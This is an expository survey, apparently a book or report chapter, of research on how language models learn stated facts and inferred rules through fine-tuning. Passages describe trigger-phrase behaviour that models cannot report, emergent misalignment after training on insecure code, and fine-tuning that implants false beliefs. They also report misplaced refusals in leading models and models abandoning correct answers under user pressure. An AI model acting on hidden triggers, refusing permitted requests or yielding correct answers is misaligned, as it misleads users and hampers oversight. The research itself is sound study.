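*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) is a better test of whether models can draw conclusions. It has 75 imaginary news items, with five questions about the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28). Qwen models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights usually answered correctly when the news was in the prompt. They did poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on the news, even though they could reason in writing before answering.

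Park and colleagues compared three ways to produce better training text. The model either paraphrased the news, wrote about its implications, or made up questions and answered them. In the last method, which they call Self-QA, they gave the model the news in one conversation and asked for a series of questions. In a second conversation, they gave it the news and one of the questions, and told it to answer with its reasoning but without mentioning the news. They then removed the news and trained the model on the question and answer alone, using 1,024 such conversations for each news item.

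Self-QA worked best. For the larger models, it did nearly as well as putting the facts in the prompt on mathematics and programming, but it fell further short in the other three subjects, which included scientific discoveries and political events. Paraphrases helped much less. The scores somewhat overstate how well fine-tuning works, because the researchers saved the model at several points in training and reported the version that did best on the test questions.

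When Park and colleagues left the news in front of each question and answer during training, the model learned almost nothing. They call this contextual shadowing. The slopes in the lookup table for the reversal curse may explain it. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 without the news, the slope is −0.9. If the news raises that probability to 0.98, the slope shrinks to −0.02, so training changes the model very little. Lampinen and colleagues suspected a similar effect when they found that their generated inferences worked better as separate training examples than as parts of one document.

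This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that a model combined two facts more easily when they appeared in the same document. But their first fact did not reveal the second, so the model still had something to learn from the second. When a document states a rule and then repeats it in other words, the model has much less to learn from the repetition.

### Stored answers or a general ability

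A sceptic could say that none of this teaches a model to reason from what it knows, because someone else has done the reasoning in advance and the model has memorised the results. Lampinen and colleagues partly accept this in *Latent learning*, noting that whoever prepares the inferences has to guess which ones will matter later. A developer who trains the firm's model on "an invoice for 730 needs two signatures" has prepared it to say how many signatures that invoice needs. The same text may not help the model answer a supplier who asks why his payment is late, when the reason is that the second signatory is on holiday.

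Whether the objection is right depends on what counts as general. One test is to ask a model new questions about a fact after it has seen some inferences from that fact. Yang and colleagues' models did well on questions from an existing reading test, and Park and colleagues' models could work out addiplications. A thousand questions can't cover every pair of numbers, so Park and colleagues' models had probably learned to apply the definition, even if they had seen some of the easier sums before.

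A harder test uses facts for which the model has seen no inferences. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) ran it in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate nonsense hierarchies, each described in 7,140 documents, and also trained it on inferences drawn from the documents for the first hierarchy only. If training on inferences taught a general ability, the model should have become better at drawing conclusions about both hierarchies.

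It measurably outperformed ordinary fine-tuning only on the first hierarchy, even though the second had the same shape. The researchers suspect that some of the gain in reversing facts on the first hierarchy came from inferences identical to the test questions. So the sceptic seems to be right about conclusions of this kind.

Earlier experiments did find some transfer to facts given no special treatment. Allen-Zhu and Li's models got better at retrieving other people's details after training on varied biographies of celebrities, and Feng and colleagues' models could derive the consequences of new facts about people and cities. But the first result involved only retrieval, not inference, and in the second, the new facts used a relation the model had already trained on. Chaudhry and colleagues gave their second hierarchy new names and changed most of its properties, so their model could reuse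 much less of what it had learned.

They had more success training the model to reason before answering. A stronger model first wrote a few examples of useful reasoning, in which it recalled related facts, asked itself questions and checked possible answers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to 974 questions about the first hierarchy. Gemini then did about as well on the second hierarchy as on the first, and its results on syllogisms in the first were comparable to those of a model with all the documents in its prompt. The other fine-tuned models had also been given reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning, so the extra practice alone doesn't explain the difference.

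Reversing an isolated fact remained hard. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model went through the invented celebrities one at a time. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond had designed a floating city and that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and rejected both. The same strategy could find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The model did better than one given ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts. But it was usually wrong on the first attempt and did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt, partly because its checks were unreliable.

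Before the model started reasoning, the questions also indicated which body of facts to search. The researchers began every question about one of the two hierarchies with a phrase that identified it, to keep the hierarchies apart during training.

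## Learning from examples what no document states

The firm's old invoice records never mention a threshold, so a model trained on them can name 500 only if it infers the figure from thousands of amounts and signatures. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can make such inferences. One reason was that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

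Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to infer a hidden fact from many training examples, none of which states it. The model must also be able to use the fact in tasks that look different from the examples, without writing out its reasoning.

### An unnamed city

In the best-known of their five tasks, the researchers gave codenames such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each codename had about 5,000 training examples, each giving the distance or compass direction between the codenamed city and an ordinary one. To keep the model from matching distances it had memorised in pretraining, they added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. They also left out ordinary cities within 2,000 km of the codenamed one, because these would have revealed the answer.

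It takes a few distances to identify a city. The first row below gives three distances from City 50337. Those to Sydney and Santiago come from the paper's examples, and the one to Nairobi is made up. The other rows give the real distances from four candidate cities, in kilometres.

| | Sydney | Santiago | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 50337, in training | 16,900 | 11,800 | 6,400 |
| Paris | 17,000 | 11,600 | 6,500 |
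| London | 17,000 | 11,700 | 6,800 |
| Madrid | 17,700 | 10,700 | 6,200 |
| Berlin | 16,100 | 12,500 | 6,400 |

With the added error and the rounding, a training distance can be off by up to 250 km. The distance to Sydney therefore rules out Madrid and Berlin but leaves Paris and London. The distance to Nairobi rules out London, though on its own it would have favoured Berlin.

A person with a map can compare all three distances at once, whereas the model received each one in a separate training example. It probably infers that City 50337 is Paris because it already knows roughly how far Paris is from most places. A change to the weights that makes the model treat City 50337 like Paris improves its predictions on all 5,000 examples, while memorising each distance would take many separate changes.

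The researchers trained ten GPT-3.5 models this way. When asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models also had to choose a dish commonly eaten in the city from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries. They gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

The question about food requires a second step, from the city to its cuisine. Balesni and colleagues' models failed at such two-step inferences when the entity linking the steps was an invented person. Here the link is Paris, which the model had learned a great deal about in pretraining.

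Models tend to answer "Paris" to questions about unknown cities anyway, so the researchers needed baselines. For open questions, they measured how often a trained model gave the same answer when asked about the other codenames. For multiple-choice questions, they used the untrained model. The trained models consistently scored above both baselines.

The models succeeded only if the hidden city was famous. In an earlier attempt with Ankara, they identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could distinguish Paris from London, but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. They also had some help, because every example included the instruction that the codenames stood for real cities.

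### Functions, coins and hidden bits

In the second task, the researchers gave random six-letter names to 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and x mod 2. The training examples were short pieces of code that applied a function to a number and printed the result. After training, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition of most of the functions. In a separate run with larger constants, it could define x + 883, which is unlikely to have appeared often in its pretraining data.

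The models could also name an input that would produce a given output, although the training examples always gave the input first. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model that has inferred "add 14" can use what it learned in pretraining about undoing addition. A model has no such general knowledge to help it get from a film title to Daphne Barrington.

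Success varied a lot between similar functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having inferred x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. They struggled with functions such as 3x + 2 that combine two operations. When they had to apply one function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

The third task used coins that landed on one side 50%, 70% or 80% of the time, and each training example reported a single flip. The number of flips n that someone needs to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence is roughly given by

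√n · (0.8 − 0.7) / (√(0.7 · 0.3) + √(0.8 · 0.2)) = 1.28

which works out at about 121. The researchers' exact calculation gives 122. A model that can tell the coins apart must therefore have combined at least that many examples.

When asked whether a coin had a bias of 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but the models trained on an 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. So the weights contained a distinction that the models' answers alone did not reveal. The models also exaggerated the bias. After training on an 80% coin, they gave the more likely side a probability of more than 90%.

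In the fourth task, eight variables had hidden values, each 0 or 1. Each example showed only whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even, so the model could learn a value only by combining examples. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In all these tasks, a name such as City 50337 signalled that there was something to learn about, and the model could attach what it learned to that name. The fifth task had no such names. The researchers chose two of five functions, and each example showed three inputs and their outputs from one of the two, without identifying which. When the models had to pick both functions from a list, they did poorly, though better than the baseline. The firm's invoice records resemble this task more than the one with cities, because nothing in them stands for the threshold.

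GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers trained both on. These are 2023 models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

### When training works better than the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model essentially failed on the city, coin and hidden-variable tasks, and going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped. By contrast, when a text states facts directly, models usually draw better conclusions from them with the text in the prompt than after training on it.

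A model can use attention to find a sentence in the prompt that states the answer. But no sentence states that City 50337 is Paris, so the model would have to compare many distances in a single forward pass. During training, it can make the same comparison gradually, over thousands of small changes to its weights. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with invented derivatives, extra examples also helped much more in training than in the prompt.

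The comparison favoured training over prompting. Training used thousands of examples per city, and the researchers had chosen tasks that would demonstrate learning from training data. They also did not let the prompted model write out its reasoning. A current model allowed to do this would probably identify Paris from a dozen distances.

### Models that describe their own habits

The hidden fact can also be about the model itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of choosing a gamble over a safer option, such as a 50% chance of a larger reward over a sure smaller one. The training data never labelled these choices as risky, but the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

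Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on openly available models from Google and Alibaba. They asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and counted how often the answer fitted the training. After ordinary fine-tuning with adapters, the answers fitted 100% of the time for risky choices and 82% for insecure code.

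They also trained a model to play a game in which it tries to get another player to say a certain word without saying it first. When asked which word it wanted the user to say, the model gave answers that fitted "ring" 72% of the time and "spring" 68% of the time. The trained habit is fairly complicated here, and the question is about its purpose.

Such answers also change with later training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow sets of bad examples. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings moved back after further training corrected their behaviour. The effect was strong in models trained on harmful trivia answers, but weaker and less consistent in those trained on code.

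### A whole character from a few habits

Models may infer much more than a risk-seeking disposition from their training examples. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley and other members of the same group fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. They trained another model on 90 harmless biographical answers that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, and it took on his character in other conversations.

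The inference resembles the one about City 50337. Many small facts fit together if the writer lives in the 19th century, and the model already knows a lot about how people wrote then. But nobody asked for a 19th-century character. The examples would fit a modern assistant that uses old names for birds equally well, which is the reading most users would want.

Later research has looked at how far a trained character spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the answer often follows a simple formula. If p is how often the character appears on topics like those in training, and p′ is how often it appears on a different topic, then

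Φ⁻¹(p′) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and a and b have to be fitted for each pair of topics. With a = −1 and b = 1, for example, a character that appears in 50% of answers on the training topic would appear in 16% on the other topic. If further training raised the first figure to 84%, the second would rise to 50%.

The relationship is inconvenient for developers who want to confine a habit to the intended topics. The formula mostly still held under two common ways of restraining fine-tuning, which limit the size or complexity of the changes to the weights. These methods reduced the spread to other topics, but generally only by making the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

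*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines habits that a model learns when the prompt opens with a particular phrase. These habits spread further when the model represents its character under that phrase as similar to its usual character. They also spread further if earlier fine-tuning had changed the usual character. The same examples can therefore have narrow effects in one model and broad effects in another, depending on each model's earlier training.

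### One vector for behaviour and self-description

It would be natural to think that a model that calls itself risk-seeking has observed its own choices. Wang and colleagues propose a much simpler explanation, in which fine-tuning adds one constant vector to the numbers inside the model. If h is the vector of numbers at some layer, the fine-tuned model computes

h′ = h + v

with the same v whatever the text is about. Suppose that the model already had a direction for "risk" among its internal representations, and that v points that way. The later layers that choose between two lotteries take this direction into account, and so do those that choose a word to complete "I prefer". Adding v would then make the model gamble and also make it say that it likes gambling, without either one causing the other.

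An ordinary adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and B and A are the thin tables described earlier. With a width of 64, which Wang and colleagues used, the added vector could point in a different direction for every text. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 model, then recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line.

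They then removed the adapter and added a fixed vector along that line to the original model, which reproduced much of the effect. They also trained a vector alone, without an adapter, and it did as well as the adapter or better on risky choices, cities and functions. The ten words closest to the vector extracted from a model trained to play safe included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet".

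Bozoukov and colleagues extended the test to insecure code and the word game. They used adapters of width 1, where A is a single row a and B a single column b, so that

BAx = (a·x) b

Such an adapter can only add multiples of b, so it is not very surprising that a fixed vector could reproduce its effects. The more informative result is that these tiny adapters, each on one layer, almost matched large adapters on all layers. Models with the tiny adapters gave fitting self-descriptions as often as models with the large ones for risky choices, slightly more often for insecure code (85% against 82%), and 6 to 12 percentage points less often in the word game.

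The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost at right angles to each other, and adding one did little to produce the self-description that went with the other habit. So the models seem to learn a separate self-description with each habit, rather than relying in both cases on a general ability to observe their own behaviour.

### Where the explanation runs out

For cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the codename. A vector that pushed every sentence towards Paris would not help when the training data contain five hidden cities. The explanation therefore covers these tasks only in a weaker form, in which the model learns a separate vector for each name. It is also unclear what these vectors represent. They differed from one training run to the next, and they were very different from the obvious candidate, which for London is the difference between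 the model's representations of "London" and the codename.

With adapters on all layers, Gemma learned the training tasks for cities and functions but could answer hardly any new questions about them. It could answer such questions when the adapters were on a single layer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger adapters fitted the training examples too closely. So whether a model infers the hidden fact may depend on technical choices unrelated to the examples.

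Conditional habits are harder to explain with a constant vector. In one task, the model had to take risks if a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and play safe otherwise. A constant vector still produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples, perhaps because it changed what the model attended to and so made it respond to the trigger. But the model could not report that it had such a trigger, and it did worse on questions about the trigger than before training. A signature threshold is also a condition, so it is more like the trigger than a general taste for risk. A model trained on the firm's records might therefore follow the threshold without being able to state it.

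*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports that how far unsafe behaviour spread depended on the depth of the fine-tuned layers. Adding vectors at different depths did not reproduce this pattern, so a vector can bring out a trait without explaining how far ordinary fine-tuning would spread it.

### Habits that models cannot report

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested a habit that has no obvious name. He fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 900 recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes. The share of dishes for which the model chose none of the five rose from 4% to 90%. But when asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the model named only 0.16 of the five on average.

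The untrained model had named 0.48, so Agarwal says training reduced the model's ability to report its constraints. That comparison is odd, because the untrained model had no ban to report and can only have scored by chance. It is clearer that 900 examples of the ban did not teach the model to state it. Adding 20 examples in which the model correctly listed all five ingredients did not help.

A further test suggests why. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes before training, but only 36% after. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded recipes that left the ingredients out, the figure fell to 14%. The model had apparently learned to avoid the words, even when describing someone else's cooking. This would make it hard for the model to state that it avoids butter, for example, because it would have to use the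 word.

The model still had some access to what it had learned. When asked which ingredients it would use itself, it gave answers that matched its later recipes 88% of the time. Always guessing its usual choice for each ingredient would have matched 77% of the time. As with the coins, the result depends on how the model is asked. But the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of rule, and someone should repeat it with larger models.

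Models are also poor at describing habits that no one has recently trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user disagreed, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves.

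These results are compatible with those on risk-seeking models. Fine-tuning only on gambles gives a model one strong tendency, which it already has a word for. How often a model gives in to users on questions about law, compared with questions about chemistry, results from its whole training and may not be represented anywhere in a single forward pass. Blandfort and Pawar suggest something similar. They also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

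### Facts and procedures in pretraining

All these experiments use small sets of training examples that someone made for the purpose. Pretraining data are too large and varied to control in this way, so researchers have to work backwards from a model's answer to the documents that contributed to it. One method is the influence function, which estimates how an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. For a document z, a question q and an answer y, it is

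I(z) = −∇log p(y | q; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

A training step on z moves the weights in the direction −∇L(z; θ), and the formula estimates whether that step would make the answer more probable. H is a table describing how sharply the total training loss curves around the current weights. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens. The models drew on mostly different documents for each factual question. For simple mathematics, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on other questions of the same type. Many of the most influential documents showed how to find a solution with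 a formula or code.

One would expect this if the models had learned a method instead of storing answers. A page that shows how to calculate a percentage can help with any percentage, while a page that gives one mountain's height is little use for finding another's. However, the distinction between facts and procedures is different from the distinction between what is stated and what is shown by example. Ruis (2024) says in her own summary that the useful documents either described a procedure in general terms or applied it to a case, so the models may have learned their methods from both.

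The evidence on factual questions is less clear than it seems. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that documents supporting the correct fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. It also cites research in which influence functions mostly picked up surface features of the text, or general concepts rather than the specific trait in question. Some of the overlap between mathematical questions might therefore reflect similar wording and notation.

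*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) tested the value of procedures more directly. It gave models extra text that contained either facts, such as definitions and theorems, or procedures, such as plans for solving a problem and ways to check the answer. Both helped, but procedures generally helped more. Since the models received the procedures as text, this is also evidence that a capable model can make good use of a method described to it.

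### Statements and examples compared

In ordinary use, the typical problem with learning from examples is that a model applies a habit in the wrong place. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched automatically for such mistakes in leading models. In the search for misplaced refusals, all 75 prompts produced for GPT-5.1 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to a misplaced refusal, compared with only 1% of those for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures do not measure how often users would encounter them.

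The table below compares the two ways a model can learn information that it has to store in its weights. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they illustrate each way but don't measure the difference between them.

| | Stated in documents | Exemplified in training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Reportability** | Usually good if the question follows the order of the text. GPT-3 gave the right name for 97% of descriptions, but almost never the reverse. | Good for some habits and poor for others. Models called themselves risk-seeking 100% of the time, but one could name almost none of its five banned ingredients. |
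| **Use in new tasks** | Often weak without written reasoning. Models recalled at least 97% of new facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them. | Good when the examples point to something the model already knows well, such as Paris. Weak for unfamiliar or complicated regularities. |
| **Data needed** | One sentence can contain the whole rule, but models often need it in several wordings and orders. Five varied biographies per person were enough for 97% accuracy on simple questions. | Often hundreds or thousands of examples. Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 per city, and telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin takes at least 122 flips. |
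| **Typical failure** | The model recites the information but does not use it. | The model learns a different regularity that fits the same examples, or applies the right one too widely. |

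## What makes a model take up a stated claim

A developer who trains a model on a stated claim can attribute it to a respected source or an anonymous one, present it in an article or a conversation, and include other texts that support or contradict it. The training data can also include examples that conflict with the claim. Researchers have varied all of these conditions, though usually one at a time and on different models.

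### Tags that mark useful text

People learn which sources to rely on. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn this too, from ordinary training and without a list of good sources. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov (2024), in a short online summary with the same title, gives the example of a Wikipedia page stating that "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a post on the message board 4chan stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. A model that had learned to rely on Wikipedia should later treat bgn as Darwin more readily than it treats qwe as Curie.

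Models already have many associations with real websites, so the researchers used random six-character strings, called tags, to stand for sources. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. Then they fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

The first stage of training mixed definitions with questions and answers, each as a separate text. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Definitions with one tag were always right, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answers about xyz described a queen. Definitions with the other tag were always wrong, so a definition might link abc to Socrates when the answers about abc didn't fit him. Only definitions with the first tag helped the model predict the answers.

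In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well. But when the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had the helpful tag. They call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do this.

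The effect held across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases, though the paper calls it "small but significant". The gap was wider when the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, although it did worse on those questions overall.

They also made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right for half of its definitions, the model ignored the tags. When the helpful tag was right 95% of the time, the model used wrong definitions with that tag more than right definitions with the other tag. In those cases, the tag outweighed the training answers about the same alias.

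The second stage also included some definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen. The model was better at naming the people behind these aliases than those behind aliases defined with the helpful tag, which doesn't fit the idea that it had learned to rely on the helpful tag. The researchers cannot explain this result. Perhaps the model had mostly learned to give less weight to definitions with the unhelpful tag. When the researchers trained on the data from both stages at once, however, the model did better with the helpful tag than with the new one.

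The effect became noticeable in models with a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. This may depend more on knowledge than on size itself, since a model has to know something about Socrates to benefit from a correct definition of him. The definitions also had to end with the person's name, as the reversal curse would predict. Pretraining on text was not essential, because weak versions of the effect appeared in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles, and the effect also appeared in a network that reads images of digits.

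### During training or at the time of the question

The difference between the tags could arise when the model learns the definition or later, when it answers a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined one hypothesis for each possibility.

The first hypothesis, selective retrieval, is that the model stores all the definitions but learns to retrieve only the helpful ones when it answers. If it did this by checking the tag, its internal activations should show which tag an alias had. The researchers trained linear probes to detect this while the model processed a question, but the probes failed. The method can work, since the probes succeeded when the definitions began with the alias instead of the tag. Krasheninnikov concludes in his summary that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete as stated. The model might still retrieve only from the part of its weights where it stores helpful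 definitions, without representing the tag at all.

The other hypothesis, gradient alignment, concerns the training step. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes that shows how the loss L changes with each weight. If the model takes a small training step of size η on a definition D, the loss on a question Q about the same alias becomes approximately

L(Q; θ − η∇L(D)) ≈ L(Q; θ) − η ∇L(D)·∇L(Q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without answering the question any better.

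The researchers measured the angle between these gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the helpful tag. This supports the idea that the difference arises in training. But by the formula above, a definition can improve the answers only if its gradient is at least partly aligned with theirs, so the measurement largely restates the effect and does little to explain it. It is still unclear why the first stage aligned the gradients more for one tag than for the other.

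A possible cause is the batch size, the number of examples the algorithm averages over before each change to the weights. Earlier theoretical work suggests that small batches favour weights for which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. Consistent with this, the effect faded with larger batches and practically vanished when each step used nearly all the data. But the models trained with large batches also did worse on every kind of question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

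### Famous names and consistent documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested source credibility with more realistic text. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, with about 40,000 documents per claim, to teach Llama models false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then had Claude rewrite the documents in several ways. One version replaced all the fictional people and institutions with famous, credible ones, another replaced them with believable invented ones, and a third removed every name and affiliation.

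The models took up the claims about equally well from all three versions of the documents. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also changed much more than the documents' apparent credibility, and the test it affected most was itself full of technical language.

In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents. Some contradicted the background story, many supported the claim only vaguely, and some still had placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude revised them with a different aim each time. The models took up the claim substantially more when the revision removed contradictions or supported the claim more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

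The sources in the two studies gave the models very different information, which may explain why the credibility finding appears to conflict with the tag experiments. A tag in the first stage perfectly predicted whether a definition agreed with other training texts. A famous name in the baking documents did not predict agreement, because every document supported the same claim regardless of who appeared in it. Llama may have learned in pretraining that some institutions are more reliable than others, but that association is surely weaker than one with a tag that is always right. The effect was small even with perfect tags, so thousands of documents that agree with each other might easily hide it.

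The two studies had similar results on consistency. The helpful tag worked only because its definitions agreed with the questions and answers, and when the tags carried no information, the model relied on that agreement alone. Neither study had two realistic sources contradict each other about the same claim, which is when their credibility would matter most. Until someone tests this, the hypothetical firm should worry more about an old memo that gives the threshold as 400 than about whether a well-known auditor signs the letter in its training documents.

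Variety in the documents also made a difference. Slocum and colleagues always used 40,000 documents but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single background text. More variety hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved results on tests of whether they used the claim in other contexts.

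### Text that a model can predict without the fact

This divide may arise because a model can often predict a plain statement without learning anything it could use elsewhere. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that plain statements mostly teach a model which words occur together. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital city famous for an animal. Andoria's capital, for example, was Copperton, famous for its lion. They wrote these facts in two forms and trained models on one or the other.

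The first form stated the capital in ten plain wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The second referred to the capital only indirectly. In an example with real places, a passage assigns red to London, green to Paris and blue to Rome, then states that the capital of France is green. Predicting the word "green" requires linking France to Paris as its capital and finding the colour of Paris in the passage. A model can't succeed by memorising a link between France and green, because the colours change from one passage to the next, or by counting which words occur together, because London and Rome appear alongside France as often as Paris does.

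To see what the models had learned, the researchers compared two probabilities:

negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should find "Copperton" much more likely after "is" than after "is not", so the ratio of the two probabilities should be well above 1. The ratio was close to 1 after training on the plain sentences and clearly higher after training on the indirect passages.

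The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with five solved examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. An example of a two-step question is "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?"

| Model and training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain sentences | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, indirect passages | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
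| Llama 3 70B, plain sentences | 100 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, indirect passages | 97.5 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B, plain sentences | 100 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B, indirect passages | 95.0 | 98.8 | 81.2 |

With plain sentences, the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. The scores on two-step questions are surprisingly high, since Balesni and colleagues' models were at chance when they had to combine two facts about invented people directly. An obvious difference is that the indirect passages give a model practice in using the capital in a further step, which ordinary statements do not. But this experiment had only 20 chains of facts, so the result needs repeating on a larger set.

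Zhang and colleagues also undid the training one layer at a time. Answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers after training on plain sentences, but on changes in the lowest third of layers after training on indirect passages. When a fact is stored that low, the model has many layers left in which to use it. It is less clear how the model could use such a fact as the second step, because Feng and colleagues found that a new fact had to be in the later layers for that.

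On real facts that had recently appeared on Wikipedia, the advantage of indirect passages was smaller. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61% of multi-step questions after training on plain statements and 75% after training on indirect passages. The larger Llama model scored 78% and 86%. On direct questions, the type of training again made no difference, and every score was close to 98%.

A partial remedy for a developer who has only plain statements is to train the model on them, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and then train it on the same text again. Resetting the upper layers removes much of what the model was using to predict the sentences, so the lower layers have more left to learn. When the researchers tried this on Llama 3 8B, accuracy on two-step questions about the invented countries rose from 39% to 51%. Training only the lower layers from the start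 did not help much, probably because the model then learned the word associations there instead.

The researchers call what the better-trained models learned "true factual association", which may claim too much. The experiments show that the models could use the facts in more ways after training on text that required them to use the facts. The same approach might work for the signature rule. A training document could describe an invoice for 730 that Anna handled and one for 410 that Ben handled, then say that the one needing two signatures was Anna's. Predicting "Anna's" would require knowing the threshold. This is compatible with the advice to support a claim directly, because such a text can make the rule clear without stating it. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only these two forms of text, and note that rewriting ordinary documents in the indirect form could be complicated.

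### Questions, articles and chats

Developers more often have to choose between articles and conversations, and two large studies seem to disagree on that choice. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, trained nearly 700 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash models to follow up a gap between learning facts and learning style. After fine-tuning on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, Gemini Pro answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. But when the researchers taught it a tone of voice from sample chats, a judge matched its responses to the right tone 96% of the time.

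To find out why, they presented invented facts in several formats, with about 10,000 characters per fact in each. They kept only the test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in the prompt. Short questions and answers were the best training format, or close to it, on every test except reasoning. Articles did poorly throughout, and short questions and answers beat them even at preparing a model to fill a gap in an article.

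Worked examples of longer arguments were the best training data for problems that required a fact as one step in such an argument, but accuracy was fairly low with every format. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. The models usually gave a wrong number of about the right size, for example 912 donors instead of 578. A model could get a threshold of 500 wrong in the same way. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of text grew in proportion.

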